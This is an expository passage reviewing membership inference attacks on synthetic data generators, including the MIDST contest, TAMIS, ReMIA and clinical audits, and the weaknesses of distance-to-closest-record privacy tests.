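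Gen-LRA's lead is larger, but the selection of runs may exaggerate it. If Ward and colleagues, who designed Gen-LRA, selected runs by the highest score of any attack, they favoured the attack that most often scored highest. The Data Plagiarism Index, by the same researchers, fell from first to fifth in average rank on AUC between the two benchmarks. This may be because the *Synth-MIA* settings list six neighbourhood sizes for it, which may have given it six chances to do well on each synthetic set.

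LOGAN had the highest AUC on 12.7% of all synthetic sets, yet it averaged slightly worse than guessing on the sets where members were most exposed. When no attack detects much, which attack ranks first is a matter of chance. The finding that no attack dominates therefore partly reflects that many of these synthetic sets contain little for any of the attacks to detect.

### Very small tables and foundation models

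A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. A user can generate a table by putting real rows into the model's prompt and asking for similar ones, without further training. The members are then the real rows in the prompt.

*Risk In Context* (Byun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 35 tables with only 32, 64 or 128 real rows. It compared three foundation models with three generators trained on the rows and with SMOTE, an older method that creates a record by interpolating between a real record and one of its nearest neighbours. The table gives the average result of the strongest attack in each case.

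| Generator | Highest AUC | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.831 | 43.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B (foundation model) | 0.667 | 18.1% |
| TVAE | 0.627 | 6.1% |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.620 | 6.0% |
| TabDiff (diffusion model) | 0.600 | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o mini (foundation model) | 0.587 | 5.4% |
| CTGAN | 0.580 | 4.2% |

The study included the distance attack with and without calibration but reports only the strongest attack in each case, so its results don't show whether calibration raised or lowered the score.

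The lower figures are also hard to distinguish from chance. With 32 members, the AUC of a useless attack has a standard error of at least 0.05, so the best of eight independent useless attacks would average about 0.57. CTGAN's 0.580 is therefore weak evidence of any exposure. The scores for SMOTE and LLaMA are well above chance. Byun and colleagues conclude that foundation models are among the riskier generators, but GPT-4o mini scored below two of the three trained generators.

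LLaMA's results varied widely between tables, which suggests it copied heavily from some and hardly at all from others. Its highest AUC fell from 0.713 with 32 rows to 0.625 with 128. On the four most exposed tables, putting fewer real rows in each prompt cut the AUC from 0.814 to 0.702 but also destroyed most of the relationships between columns. Byun and colleagues found that much of the protection came from the model no longer producing rare values. Leaving summary statistics out of the prompt raised the AUC to 0.878, perhaps because the model then had only the individual rows to imitate.

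### The MIDST contest

A contest encourages many teams to look for the strongest attack. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, organised MIDST, a contest to attack diffusion models that generate tables. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 submissions from 71 participants.

The organisers trained each model on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. For every type of model, they gave teams 30 examples with the members revealed to develop their attacks on. They used another 20 models for a live scoreboard and 20 more for the final ranking. Half of the query records were members. Teams gave each record a confidence between 0 and 1 that it was a member, and the score was the TPR at an FPR of 10%, so guessing would score 10%.

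Teams in all four tracks knew the type of generator and had the labelled examples. In the white-box tracks they also had the models, while in the black-box tracks they had only the synthetic data. The multi-table tracks used a generator that also models linked tables, such as clients and loans.

| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, multi-table | 35% | None clearly above guessing |
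| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
| Black-box, multi-table | 23% | 20% |

The winning black-box score is well above chance but too low to identify members reliably. In the balanced contest, 71% of the records flagged at that threshold would be members. If one candidate in ten were a member, that share would fall to 22%, or 34% for the white-box winner.

One team won all four tracks. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the MIDST Challenge*, used the error that a diffusion model makes when it tries to remove noise. Suppose x is the query record, n is random noise and t is a step in the process. At step t the record keeps a share a_t of its original signal, and the model produces an estimate n̂ of the noise. The loss is

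loss(x, n, t) = ‖n̂(√a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · n, t) − n‖²

A model tends to have a smaller loss on records it trained on, but how well an attack can use this difference depends heavily on the noise. Across 1,000 noise samples, the attack ranged from no better than guessing to moderately successful.

Wu and colleagues therefore computed many losses for each record and trained a small neural network to combine them:

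1. Fix 300 noise samples and seven values of t, which gives 2,100 losses per record for the single-table model.
2. Compute these losses for known members and non-members of 20 of the labelled models.
3. Train the network to predict membership from the losses, and use the other ten labelled models to check that it generalises.
4. Compute the same losses for each query record and let the network score them.

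In white-box tests on TabDDPM, one of the single-table generators, a single noise sample gave a TPR of at most 24.7% at an FPR of 10%. The best of 1,000 noise samples reached 36.3%, and the trained network reached 44.8%. SecMI, an established attack on image diffusion models, performed close to random guessing on the same kind of model.

For the black-box tracks, the winners trained their own diffusion model on the published synthetic data and used it to compute the losses. Every synthetic record can influence this model, and labelled examples determine how much weight each loss gets. The nearest-synthetic distance, by contrast, depends on one synthetic record and a distance function that the attacker has to choose. The winning attack needs more computation than distance scoring, and it needs examples of members and non-members from similar generators. The organisers supplied these examples,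 but an insurer would have to create them.

The runner-up in the contest's black-box single-table track trained a classifier on several Gower distances to the synthetic data, along with the records' own values and the outputs of DOMIAS and another attack. Shafieinejad and colleagues give no score for distance alone, so the contest results do not show how much the other inputs added. In *Synth-MIA*, the best attack on TabDDPM averaged a TPR of 15.6% at the same FPR, which is lower than the contest's 25%, but the data and the attacker's knowledge were different.

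The contest is also poor evidence about which diffusion model is safer. Most teams concentrated on TabDDPM, and those that also attacked the other single-table model, TabSyn, did better against TabDDPM. But in *Synth-MIA*, attacks did better against TabSyn, where the highest AUC averaged 0.569, compared with 0.548 for TabDDPM. Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether TabSyn is more resistant or whether researchers have spent less effort on attacking models of its kind.

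### Knowing the generator and training a detector

An attacker who knows the type of generator can look for traces of its method. MAMA-MIA and TAMIS do this for MST and PrivBayes, two differentially private generators. Both generators choose which columns to link, count how often values occur together in those columns, add noise to the counts, and sample new records from the result. Only the counts for the linked columns carry information from the training data into the synthetic set.

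MAMA-MIA won an earlier contest called SNAKE. It repeats the generator's selection step 50 times on reference data to estimate which counts the generator probably chose. For each of these counts, it divides the frequency of the query record's values in the synthetic set by their frequency in the reference set, then averages the ratios. *TAMIS* (Andrey, Le Bars and Tommasi, 2025) infers the links between columns from the synthetic set itself and combines the frequencies into one density ratio.

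Suppose MST linked age to diagnosis and diagnosis to treatment. The density of a record is then

p(age, diagnosis) · p(diagnosis, treatment) / p(diagnosis)

If the patient's two pairs of values are 1.5 and 1.2 times as common in the synthetic set as in reality, and the diagnosis alone is 1.1 times as common, the TAMIS score is 1.5 × 1.2 / 1.1 ≈ 1.64. MAMA-MIA averages the ratios for the two pairs, which gives 1.35. Both scores are versions of the DOMIAS ratio that ignore combinations of columns the generator never measured.

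Andrey and colleagues tested TAMIS and MAMA-MIA on 50 copies of the SNAKE set-up, each with 10,000 training records. TAMIS recovered MST's links perfectly every time. When the attacker had to decide whether a whole household was in the training data, TAMIS reached an AUC of 0.78 against MST at ε = 1,000, compared with 0.75 for MAMA-MIA. Against PrivBayes at the same ε, MAMA-MIA reached 0.92 and TAMIS 0.83. Neither attack had meaningful success at ε = 1 or below.

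Households are easier targets than individuals because records from the same household resemble one another and together leave a stronger trace. The attacker also had an unusually good reference set of about 201,000 records, which included the members without identifying them.

The value of knowing the generator's exact choices is clearest for PrivBayes. Andrey and colleagues gave their attack the true links between columns, which raised its AUC from 0.79 to 0.83 when using averaged ratios on individual records at ε = 1,000. Attacks designed for the wrong generator usually did worse, though the MST version of TAMIS also worked fairly well against PrivBayes. Andrey and colleagues included no distance attack in their main comparison, so it does not show how far either method improves on GAN-Leaks.

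An attacker can also avoid choosing a distance by training a detector, but the detector's success depends on its training examples. Like the classifier that Hayes and colleagues tried, the classifier and LOGAN attacks in the Gen-LRA benchmark may mostly learn to recognise the generator's mistakes. The MIDST winners had labelled members and non-members, so their network learned to distinguish between the two.

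Detectors may have a greater advantage over distance scores for image diffusion models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a small private collection. Such a model can still produce a huge variety of other images, so a random output will rarely be close to any particular private picture. If one output in a million were a near-copy of that picture, the attacker would need about three million images for a 95% chance of seeing one. A detector could instead use weaker traces spread over many outputs, such as a shared style, although style alone does not identify an individual picture.

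### ReMIA and the most exposed records

The strongest audits use hundreds of shadow models. ReMIA, published in May 2026, is a substitute that takes less computation because it needs only two generators, trained on partly different records. Scassola and colleagues deliberately overfit its classifier so that it detects small differences caused by individual training records. They train it until it separates the two synthetic sets with an AUC of 99%.

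A comparison of ReMIA with other measures covered three datasets and up to 11 generators, each trained on 1,000 records. A measure flagged a risk if its score exceeded 0.5 in every repetition.

| Measure | Generators trained | Extra real records, as a multiple of the training set | Computing time without generator training | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR test | 1 | 1 | Under 0.2 seconds | 3 of 33 |
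| DOMIAS | 1 | 6 | 3–4 seconds | 22 of 33 |
| ReMIA | 2 | 1 | 8–23 seconds | 24 of 33 |
| Shadow models, typical record | 1,200 | 20–74 | 16 seconds to 68 minutes | 9 of 21 |
| Shadow models, isolated record | 1,200 | 20–74 | 16 seconds to 68 minutes | 19 of 21 |

The criterion for flagging is lenient, because with four repetitions chance alone would flag about one case in 16, or two of the 33. Scassola and colleagues work for Aindo, a company whose generator was among those tested.

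Scassola and colleagues' poor result for distance concerns the DCR test; they did not test the GAN-Leaks attack. Their version of DCR counts how many training records are closer to a synthetic record than to any held-out real record, and it flags a risk if the share exceeds half. A generator that produces unrealistic data will usually pass, because its records are far from all real records. For CTGAN on US census data, the share was 12.5%. GAN-Leaks compares members with non-members, so a fault that moves all synthetic records away from real ones affects both groups.

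ReMIA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those of DOMIAS across datasets and generators. But ReMIA's correlation with the shadow-model attack on the most isolated record was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. ReMIA and DOMIAS average over many records, so they can miss a severe risk to one person.

On the California housing data, for example, DOMIAS had an AUC of 0.506 against CTGAN and ReMIA had 0.510, both close to guessing. The shadow-model attack reached 0.866 on the most isolated record but only 0.518 on a typical one. A publisher who looked only at the averages would have concluded that CTGAN was safe.

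The rankings in *Synth-MIA* and the Gen-LRA paper have the same limitation. They show which attack does best on average for particular tables, generator settings and amounts of reference data, but they cannot put an upper limit on the risk. A stronger attack may exist, and an average over 1,000 members can hide one member who is almost certain to be identified.

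## Use in practice: audits of sensitive data and distance tests before release

A hospital or university that wants to publish synthetic records can first test them with membership inference attacks, because it knows whose records were in the training data. Two recent audits of health data did this, and most of their attacks did little better than guessing. Companies often run a distance to closest record (DCR) test instead, which checks the distances between synthetic and training records without trying to infer whether any particular person was a member.

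### Synthetic intensive-care stays

In February 2026 Zhumagambetov and colleagues audited four generators of intensive-care data: a GAN, a variational autoencoder, a language model and a diffusion model. Each record had nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, at ten-minute intervals over 48 hours, or 2,592 values. They trained the generators on between 25 and 21,057 stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records, and drew 20,000 synthetic stays from each. Half the query records were members. For most attacks, they first reduced each stay to 40 principal components.

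The diffusion model, Diffusion-TS, was by far the most exposed. The table gives the AUC of six attacks on it.

| Attack | 25 training stays | 50 | 100 | 500 | 21,057 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GAN-Leaks, using the distance itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| GAN-Leaks, using exp(−distance) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GAN-Leaks, calibrated | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
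| DOMIAS with kernels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| DOMIAS with a normalizing flow | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Zhumagambetov and colleagues report that every attack failed against generators trained on more than 500 stays. They conclude that such data "can be regarded as anonymous under reasonable and verifiable conditions".

The limit of 500 does not hold in general. Chen and colleagues' raw distance attack had an AUC of 0.87 against a GAN trained on 512 patients from an earlier version of the same database, although those records were yes-or-no columns instead of time series. There are also small exceptions within the audit. The distance attack had an AUC of 0.53 against the language model trained on 8,000 stays. The standard error with that many records is about 0.005, so the result is unlikely to be chance, though repeat stays by the same patients make the true error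 somewhat larger.

A few patients can be badly exposed even when the AUC is 0.50. If an attack identified 1% of members with certainty, about 210 stays in the largest training set, and guessed about everyone else, its AUC would be only 0.505. Such a group would not show up in the audit's true positive rates either, because they are measured at the median score, where half of all query records are classified as members.

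To test an outsider's reference data, Zhumagambetov and colleagues also replaced the MIMIC-IV reference set with stays from eICU, a database covering many other US hospitals, and the attacks worked about as well. They rightly warn that an attacker does not need data from the same hospital. But the attacks succeeded only against generators trained on very few stays, and in the clearest case, Diffusion-TS, the plain distance found every member without reference data. The test therefore doesn't show whether another hospital's data would help when the signal is weak, which is when calibration matters most.

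### Two scores that rounding disabled

Zhumagambetov and colleagues checked their attacks by giving them the training data in place of the synthetic data. Any working attack should then find the members easily. With all 21,057 stays, the Monte Carlo attack, raw GAN-Leaks and DOMIAS with kernels all reached an AUC of 1.00. Calibrated GAN-Leaks reached only 0.53, and LOGAN's classifier and DOMIAS with a flow both reached 0.50. Zhumagambetov and colleagues suggest that the flow could not estimate the density of this kind of data.

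The calibrated attack probably failed because of rounding. Its score is σ(−L_cal), and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the logistic function σ to exactly 1 when its input is above about 37. Distances between stays can easily exceed that. In the check, each member is at distance zero from its own copy, so its score rounds to 1. A non-member also scores 1 if it is much closer to the training data than to the reference set, and close to 0 if it is much closer to the reference set.

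With n training records and m reference records from the same population, a non-member's closest real record is in the reference set with probability m/(m + n). Members outrank those non-members and tie with the rest. Since a tie counts as half,

AUC = ½ + ½ · m/(m + n)

The split leaves at most 1,406 stays for the reference set at the largest training size. A reference set of 1,000 reproduces the published results almost exactly:

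| Training stays | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 21,057 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AUC | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| AUC from the formula | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The same fault would affect the real attack. With 20,000 realistic synthetic stays and 1,000 reference stays, about 95% of query records would be closer to the synthetic data, whether or not they were members, and most of their scores would round to 1. The calibrated attack's AUC of 0.50 is therefore very weak evidence of privacy. Ranking stays by L_cal itself would avoid the ties.

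Rounding also explains the poor results of the version of GAN-Leaks that uses exp(−distance). At 100 stays, its AUC against Diffusion-TS was exactly 0.50, with no variation between resamples, evidently because all its scores had rounded to zero. The plain distance found every member. The exp(−distance) version still passed the check, because a member's distance to itself is zero and exp(0) is 1. The check can confirm that an attack detects exact copies, but not that it can rank approximate ones.

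The evidence for privacy therefore comes mainly from the Monte Carlo attack, the plain distance and the kernel estimates. These are reasonable tests for near-copies, and the attacks' failure against large training sets suggests that the generators did not copy large numbers of stays. Zhumagambetov and colleagues go further and argue that differential privacy would make these data less useful without making them more private. Failed attacks cannot support that claim because, as acknowledged in the audit, they give only a lower limit on the risk.

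### Eight records from a student health study

*Aim High, Stay Private* (Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues, 2025) audited synthetic data from a study of about 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont. The students wore rings that measured sleep and heart rate, and answered weekly surveys about stress and health. The researchers used AIM, a differentially private generator that adds noise to counts for small groups of columns, to make synthetic versions of a 19-column ring dataset and a 108-column survey dataset.

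They first showed why removing names was not enough. By matching the week and stress score exactly, and allowing for small differences in sleep time, they linked four rows of the ring data to four rows of the survey data. These four rows from each dataset became the eight targets of a nearest-neighbour attack, which they ran as follows:

1. The attacker knows the target's values and has a random half of the real data.
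2. The attacker runs AIM many times, with and without the target in the training data, and records the target's nearest-synthetic distance each time.
3. The attacker chooses the distance that best separates the two groups of runs.
4. The attacker applies this threshold to a new synthetic set.

This design needs no correction for how unusual the target is, because it compares the target only with itself. It takes a lot of computation, so Ghasemizade and colleagues tested only ε = 10. For six targets, the curve of TPR against FPR was close to the diagonal that represents guessing. One curve was slightly above the diagonal and one was below it. They describe the curve below the diagonal as an attack that did worse than guessing, but if that result persisted over many runs, the attacker could reverse the guesses and do better than chance.

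Eight targets are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If 31% of records were exposed, a random sample of eight would still include none of them 5% of the time. These eight were not a random sample, and they may not include the students whom the generator exposes most. A row can be easy to link because nobody else had the same stress score and sleep time that week, even if its other columns are ordinary.

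The distance score is also poorly suited to AIM. By default, AIM tries to preserve the relationships between pairs of columns, so a student is more likely to affect the counts for a few pairs than to reappear as a whole row. A more relevant attack would count how often the student's values occur together. The surveys are weekly, so removing one row leaves the same student's other rows in the training data. The audit therefore tests whether an attacker can detect a row, which may be harder than detecting a student.

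Ghasemizade and colleagues argue that if the attack fails at ε = 10, then ε = 5 is a fairly conservative choice. This is reasonable for that attack, because a smaller ε means more noise. For other attacks, the formal guarantee is better evidence than the eight curves. At ε = 5 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 15% of members. A student with several rows has weaker protection if the guarantee covers only single rows.

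### How the DCR test differs from the attack

A DCR test gives one verdict on a whole dataset. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, list commercial products and medical studies that rely on it, along with several diffusion models for tables whose developers offered no other evidence of privacy. For two sets of records A and B, let d₅(A → B) be the 5th percentile of the distances from each record in A to its closest record in B. The synthetic set passes if

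d₅(synthetic → training) ≥ d₅(held-out → training)

The held-out records are real records that the generator did not train on. Their distances to the training data show how close a new person's record would normally be.

| | Nearest-neighbour attack | DCR test | Reversed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | From a query record to the closest synthetic record | From each synthetic record to the closest training record | From each training record to the closest synthetic record |
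| Comparison | A threshold, sometimes after calibration | Distances from held-out to training records | Distances from held-out to synthetic records |
| Result | A score for one person | Pass or fail for the dataset | A ratio for the dataset |

Publishers often add two similar tests. The nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides each synthetic record's distance to the closest training record by its distance to the second closest, and a low value suggests the record imitates one person. The identical match share (IMS) test counts synthetic records that exactly match a training record, and the dataset passes if at least as many held-out records do.

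The 5th percentile can hide copying because, in a synthetic set of 1,000 records, it is roughly the 50th smallest distance. A generator could copy 40 patients' records and still pass, provided that the other 960 synthetic records were farther from the training data than the held-out 5th percentile. The IMS test would probably catch exact copies, but it would miss them if the generator changed one value in each.

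In data with many repeated records, even a complete copy of the training set can pass the DCR test, though the IMS test would still reject it. If at least 5% of held-out records match a training record exactly, the 5th percentile of the held-out distances is zero, and no synthetic set can score lower. This is realistic, because about 11% of the intensive-care records in Chen and colleagues' source data were repeats.

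A harmless dataset can also fail the test. If a generator copied no real records and its output was statistically the same as new real data, the two percentiles would differ only by chance, and the dataset would fail about half the time. A generator that passes every time may be producing unrealistic records.

### Measuring from the training records instead

Wang, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data*, reverse the direction of the distance. For a chosen percentile α, they define

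rDCR = d_α(training → synthetic) / d_α(held-out → synthetic)

A ratio below 1 means the closest training records are nearer to the synthetic data than the closest held-out records. The measure now assigns a distance to each training record rather than to each synthetic row, so it concerns the people at risk.

Suppose an attacker runs the uncalibrated attack with the ratio's denominator as the distance threshold. A share α of held-out records have distances below it, so the FPR is α. If the ratio is below 1, a larger share of training records do, so the TPR exceeds the FPR. Apart from ties, a ratio below 1 at the 5th percentile therefore means that the attack beats guessing at an FPR of 5%, although the ratio does not show by how much.

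Wang and colleagues tested six generators on New York taxi trips, using 40,000 training trips, 20,000 held-out trips and 20,000 synthetic ones. At the 5th percentile, every ratio was between 1.001 and 1.016, so the raw distance attack would have done no better than guessing. At very small percentiles, the ratio for one generator, a Gaussian copula, fell below 1, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that this generator is vulnerable.

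The result may be due to chance. At the 0.1th percentile, for instance, the ratio depends on only the 40 closest training trips and the 20 closest held-out trips. A Gaussian copula also has little capacity to memorise individual trips, because it models only the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns. Small percentiles are still worth checking, because serious leaks may affect few records, but doing so reliably takes a lot of data.

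### Nine set-ups and a stronger attack

Yao and colleagues compared the DCR test with an attack much stronger than the nearest-synthetic distance. They trained three generators on each of three datasets (US census records, UK census records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data), giving nine set-ups. The generators were IndHist, which samples every column independently; Baynet, which models the links between columns; and CTGAN, a GAN for tables.

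Their attack targets one record at a time. The attacker trains 1,000 shadow models, half of them on data that includes the target record, and counts how many synthetic records match the target on random subsets of columns. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict from these counts whether the target was in the training data. The researchers test the classifier on synthetic datasets from another 1,000 models.

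Unlike in most of the earlier experiments, the AUC here is the chance that the attacker gives a higher score to a synthetic dataset made with the target's record than to one made without it. It therefore measures the risk to one person.

In seven of the nine set-ups, every synthetic dataset passed both the DCR test and a stricter combination of the DCR, NNDR and IMS tests. Both exceptions used Baynet. On the UK census, 12% of datasets failed the combined test and 1.1% failed the DCR test alone. On the bank data, 0.4% failed the combined test and none failed the DCR test. Yet in most of the set-ups, the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the 100 unusual records that Yao and colleagues chose as targets, and at least 0.8 for some.

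To check whether choosing unusual records had exaggerated the risk, they attacked all 1,000 training records in one set-up, Baynet on the US census. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54. With 1,000 test models per record, the AUC of an attack that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance cannot explain these results. Every synthetic dataset in this set-up passed the DCR test, and would have passed it at any percentile from 0 to 10%.

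The experiment includes thousands of datasets, but those from each combination of generator and data share nearly the same training data, with at most one record replaced. The main result therefore rests on nine combinations, not thousands of independent tests. It is still strong evidence that a pass does not prove privacy, since one exposed person in a dataset that passes is enough to show this.

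Some researchers use the average distance from synthetic to training records as a continuous measure of privacy. Yao and colleagues also found no correlation between this average and the AUC for different targets in the Baynet set-up, but this is weaker evidence against the measure than it looks. Replacing one record in 1,000 hardly changes the average distance, so most of its variation between targets must have been random. Even a good measure of a whole dataset's privacy could not have predicted which people were exposed.

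### Diffusion models that passed

Yao and colleagues also tested two diffusion models for tabular data, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, with the winning attacks from the MIDST contest. They trained ten models of each type and drew one synthetic dataset from each. All 20 datasets passed the DCR test. The black-box attack found more than 5% of members with no false accusations on most of the datasets, and more than 10% on some. With 200 members and 200 non-members in each test, a random ranking would find about 0.5% on average, so the datasets did leak information.

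The table gives the correlation between the average distance and the share of members found.

| Attack | Against TabDDPM | Against ClavaDDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| White-box | 0.11 | −0.03 |

If distance measured privacy well, the correlations should be clearly negative, with fewer members identified as distance increases. Yao and colleagues conclude that distance is not a reliable guide. But each correlation is based on only ten datasets. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.23 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.47, and from about −0.65 to 0.61 for the correlation of −0.03. A fairly strong relationship in the expected direction therefore remains possible for ClavaDDPM. It is much better evidence against the test that all 20 datasets passed while leaking.

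### The "Holland-Netherlands" record

The most exposed record in the nine set-ups, with an AUC of 0.94, belonged to the only person in the US census data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets CTGAN produced when its training data included this record, and in none when the record was left out.

An attacker could identify this person by searching one column. Guessing "member" whenever the value appears would find 92% of cases with no false positives. The resulting AUC of 0.96 is slightly higher than the trained classifier's. CTGAN's training method may have made the leak worse. Wang and colleagues explain that CTGAN chooses training rows by the logarithm of each category's frequency, so rare categories appear more often in training than in the data.

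All the datasets in this set-up passed the DCR test. The synthetic records with the rare value differed from the target in other columns, and other synthetic records were closer to it. Native country is only one of 15 columns, so a match there reduced the distance very little.

A nearest-neighbour attack would probably miss the leak for the same reason. The closest synthetic record would have a similar age, job and education but a different native country. Its distance from the target would be about the same whether or not CTGAN had trained on the target. Calibration would not help, because subtracting the distance to a reference record cannot add information that is missing from the distance to the closest synthetic record.

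A different distance function might detect it. If the attacker gave each category its own column and divided each column by its standard deviation, a mismatch on a value found in one record in 1,000 would add about 1,000 to the squared distance. A synthetic record with the rare value would then almost certainly be the closest. But the weighting would also apply to rare values that appear in the synthetic data by chance, so it could produce many false accusations. In Yao and colleagues' attack, the attacker doesn't have to choose a weighting because the classifier learns from the shadow models which columns matter.

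They see this as a basic limitation of distance tests. A publisher could add a check for unique values, but other leaks may involve combinations of columns that nobody thought to check.

### When the test result leaks information

An earlier paper by Ganev and De Cristofaro, *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2025), raises a different objection. According to Yao and colleagues, it shows that attackers can infer membership and even reconstruct whole training records if they have repeated access to the generator and the distance test results, and can request synthetic records with particular values.

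Suppose a platform runs the IMS test and reports how many synthetic records exactly match a training record. An attacker requests a synthetic dataset containing the values of the person they are interested in. If the reported number of matches goes from zero to one when that record appears, the person was in the training data. This works even if the generator has memorised nothing, because the test compares the attacker's guess with the private data and reports the result. A differentially private generator would not prevent the attack, because its guarantee does not cover a separate test that computes exact results from the training data.

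These are strong assumptions. Someone who downloads a single synthetic dataset with a note that it passed the tests cannot carry out the attack. The objection matters more for products that let customers generate data repeatedly and see the privacy scores each time. A publisher can avoid the problem by keeping the scores private, but the failures reported in *The DCR Delusion* occur even when nobody sees the test results. The two critiques share an author, Georgi Ganev, so they are not entirely independent, although the experiments in *The DCR Delusion* do not depend on the earlier attack.

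### The case for comparing with held-out records

A distance test with held-out records is much more informative than distance alone. In Wang and colleagues' taxi data, the 5th-percentile distance from training trips to synthetic ones was 0.118 for the Gaussian copula and 0.003 for TabDDPM, so a publisher who looked only at distance would have considered TabDDPM far riskier. But TabDDPM's synthetic trips were just as close to held-out trips, and real trips were typically that close to one another, so the short distance reflected realistic data rather than copying.

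Wang and colleagues defend the comparison with held-out records, but not the DCR test itself. They distinguish their ratio from the method in Platzer and Reutterer's *Holdout-based empirical assessment of mixed-type synthetic data* (2021), which measures the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one. That direction helps find synthetic rows that a publisher might want to inspect, while measuring from each training record is better for finding the people those rows expose.

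Another argument for the DCR test is that it takes far less computation than an attack with shadow models, as Scassola and colleagues' comparison showed. A company that publishes new data every week can run the DCR test each time, but may not have the computing power to run the stronger test as often. Yao and colleagues themselves accept that distance tests can detect the most severe failures, such as a dataset that consists mostly of copies, so a clear failure is a good reason to stop a release.

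Defenders can also object that the attackers in *The DCR Delusion* are unusually capable. They know which generator the publisher used, have other records from the same population, and train 1,000 models for each target. An outsider who has only one synthetic dataset may be unable to do this. The objection is somewhat persuasive for Baynet, where the attack relies on those resources, but much less so for the "Holland-Netherlands" record, because anyone who knew the person's native country could have found it with a simple search.

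The clinical audit offers some direct support for distance comparisons. Zhumagambetov and colleagues measured how much closer the synthetic data were, on average, to training stays than to held-out stays. They call this gap a good proxy for an attack's success, and it was largest for Diffusion-TS with small training sets, where the attacks also worked best. However, the successful attacks mostly relied on the same kind of distance, so some agreement was inevitable. Both the gap and those attacks would probably miss a leak confined to a single column.
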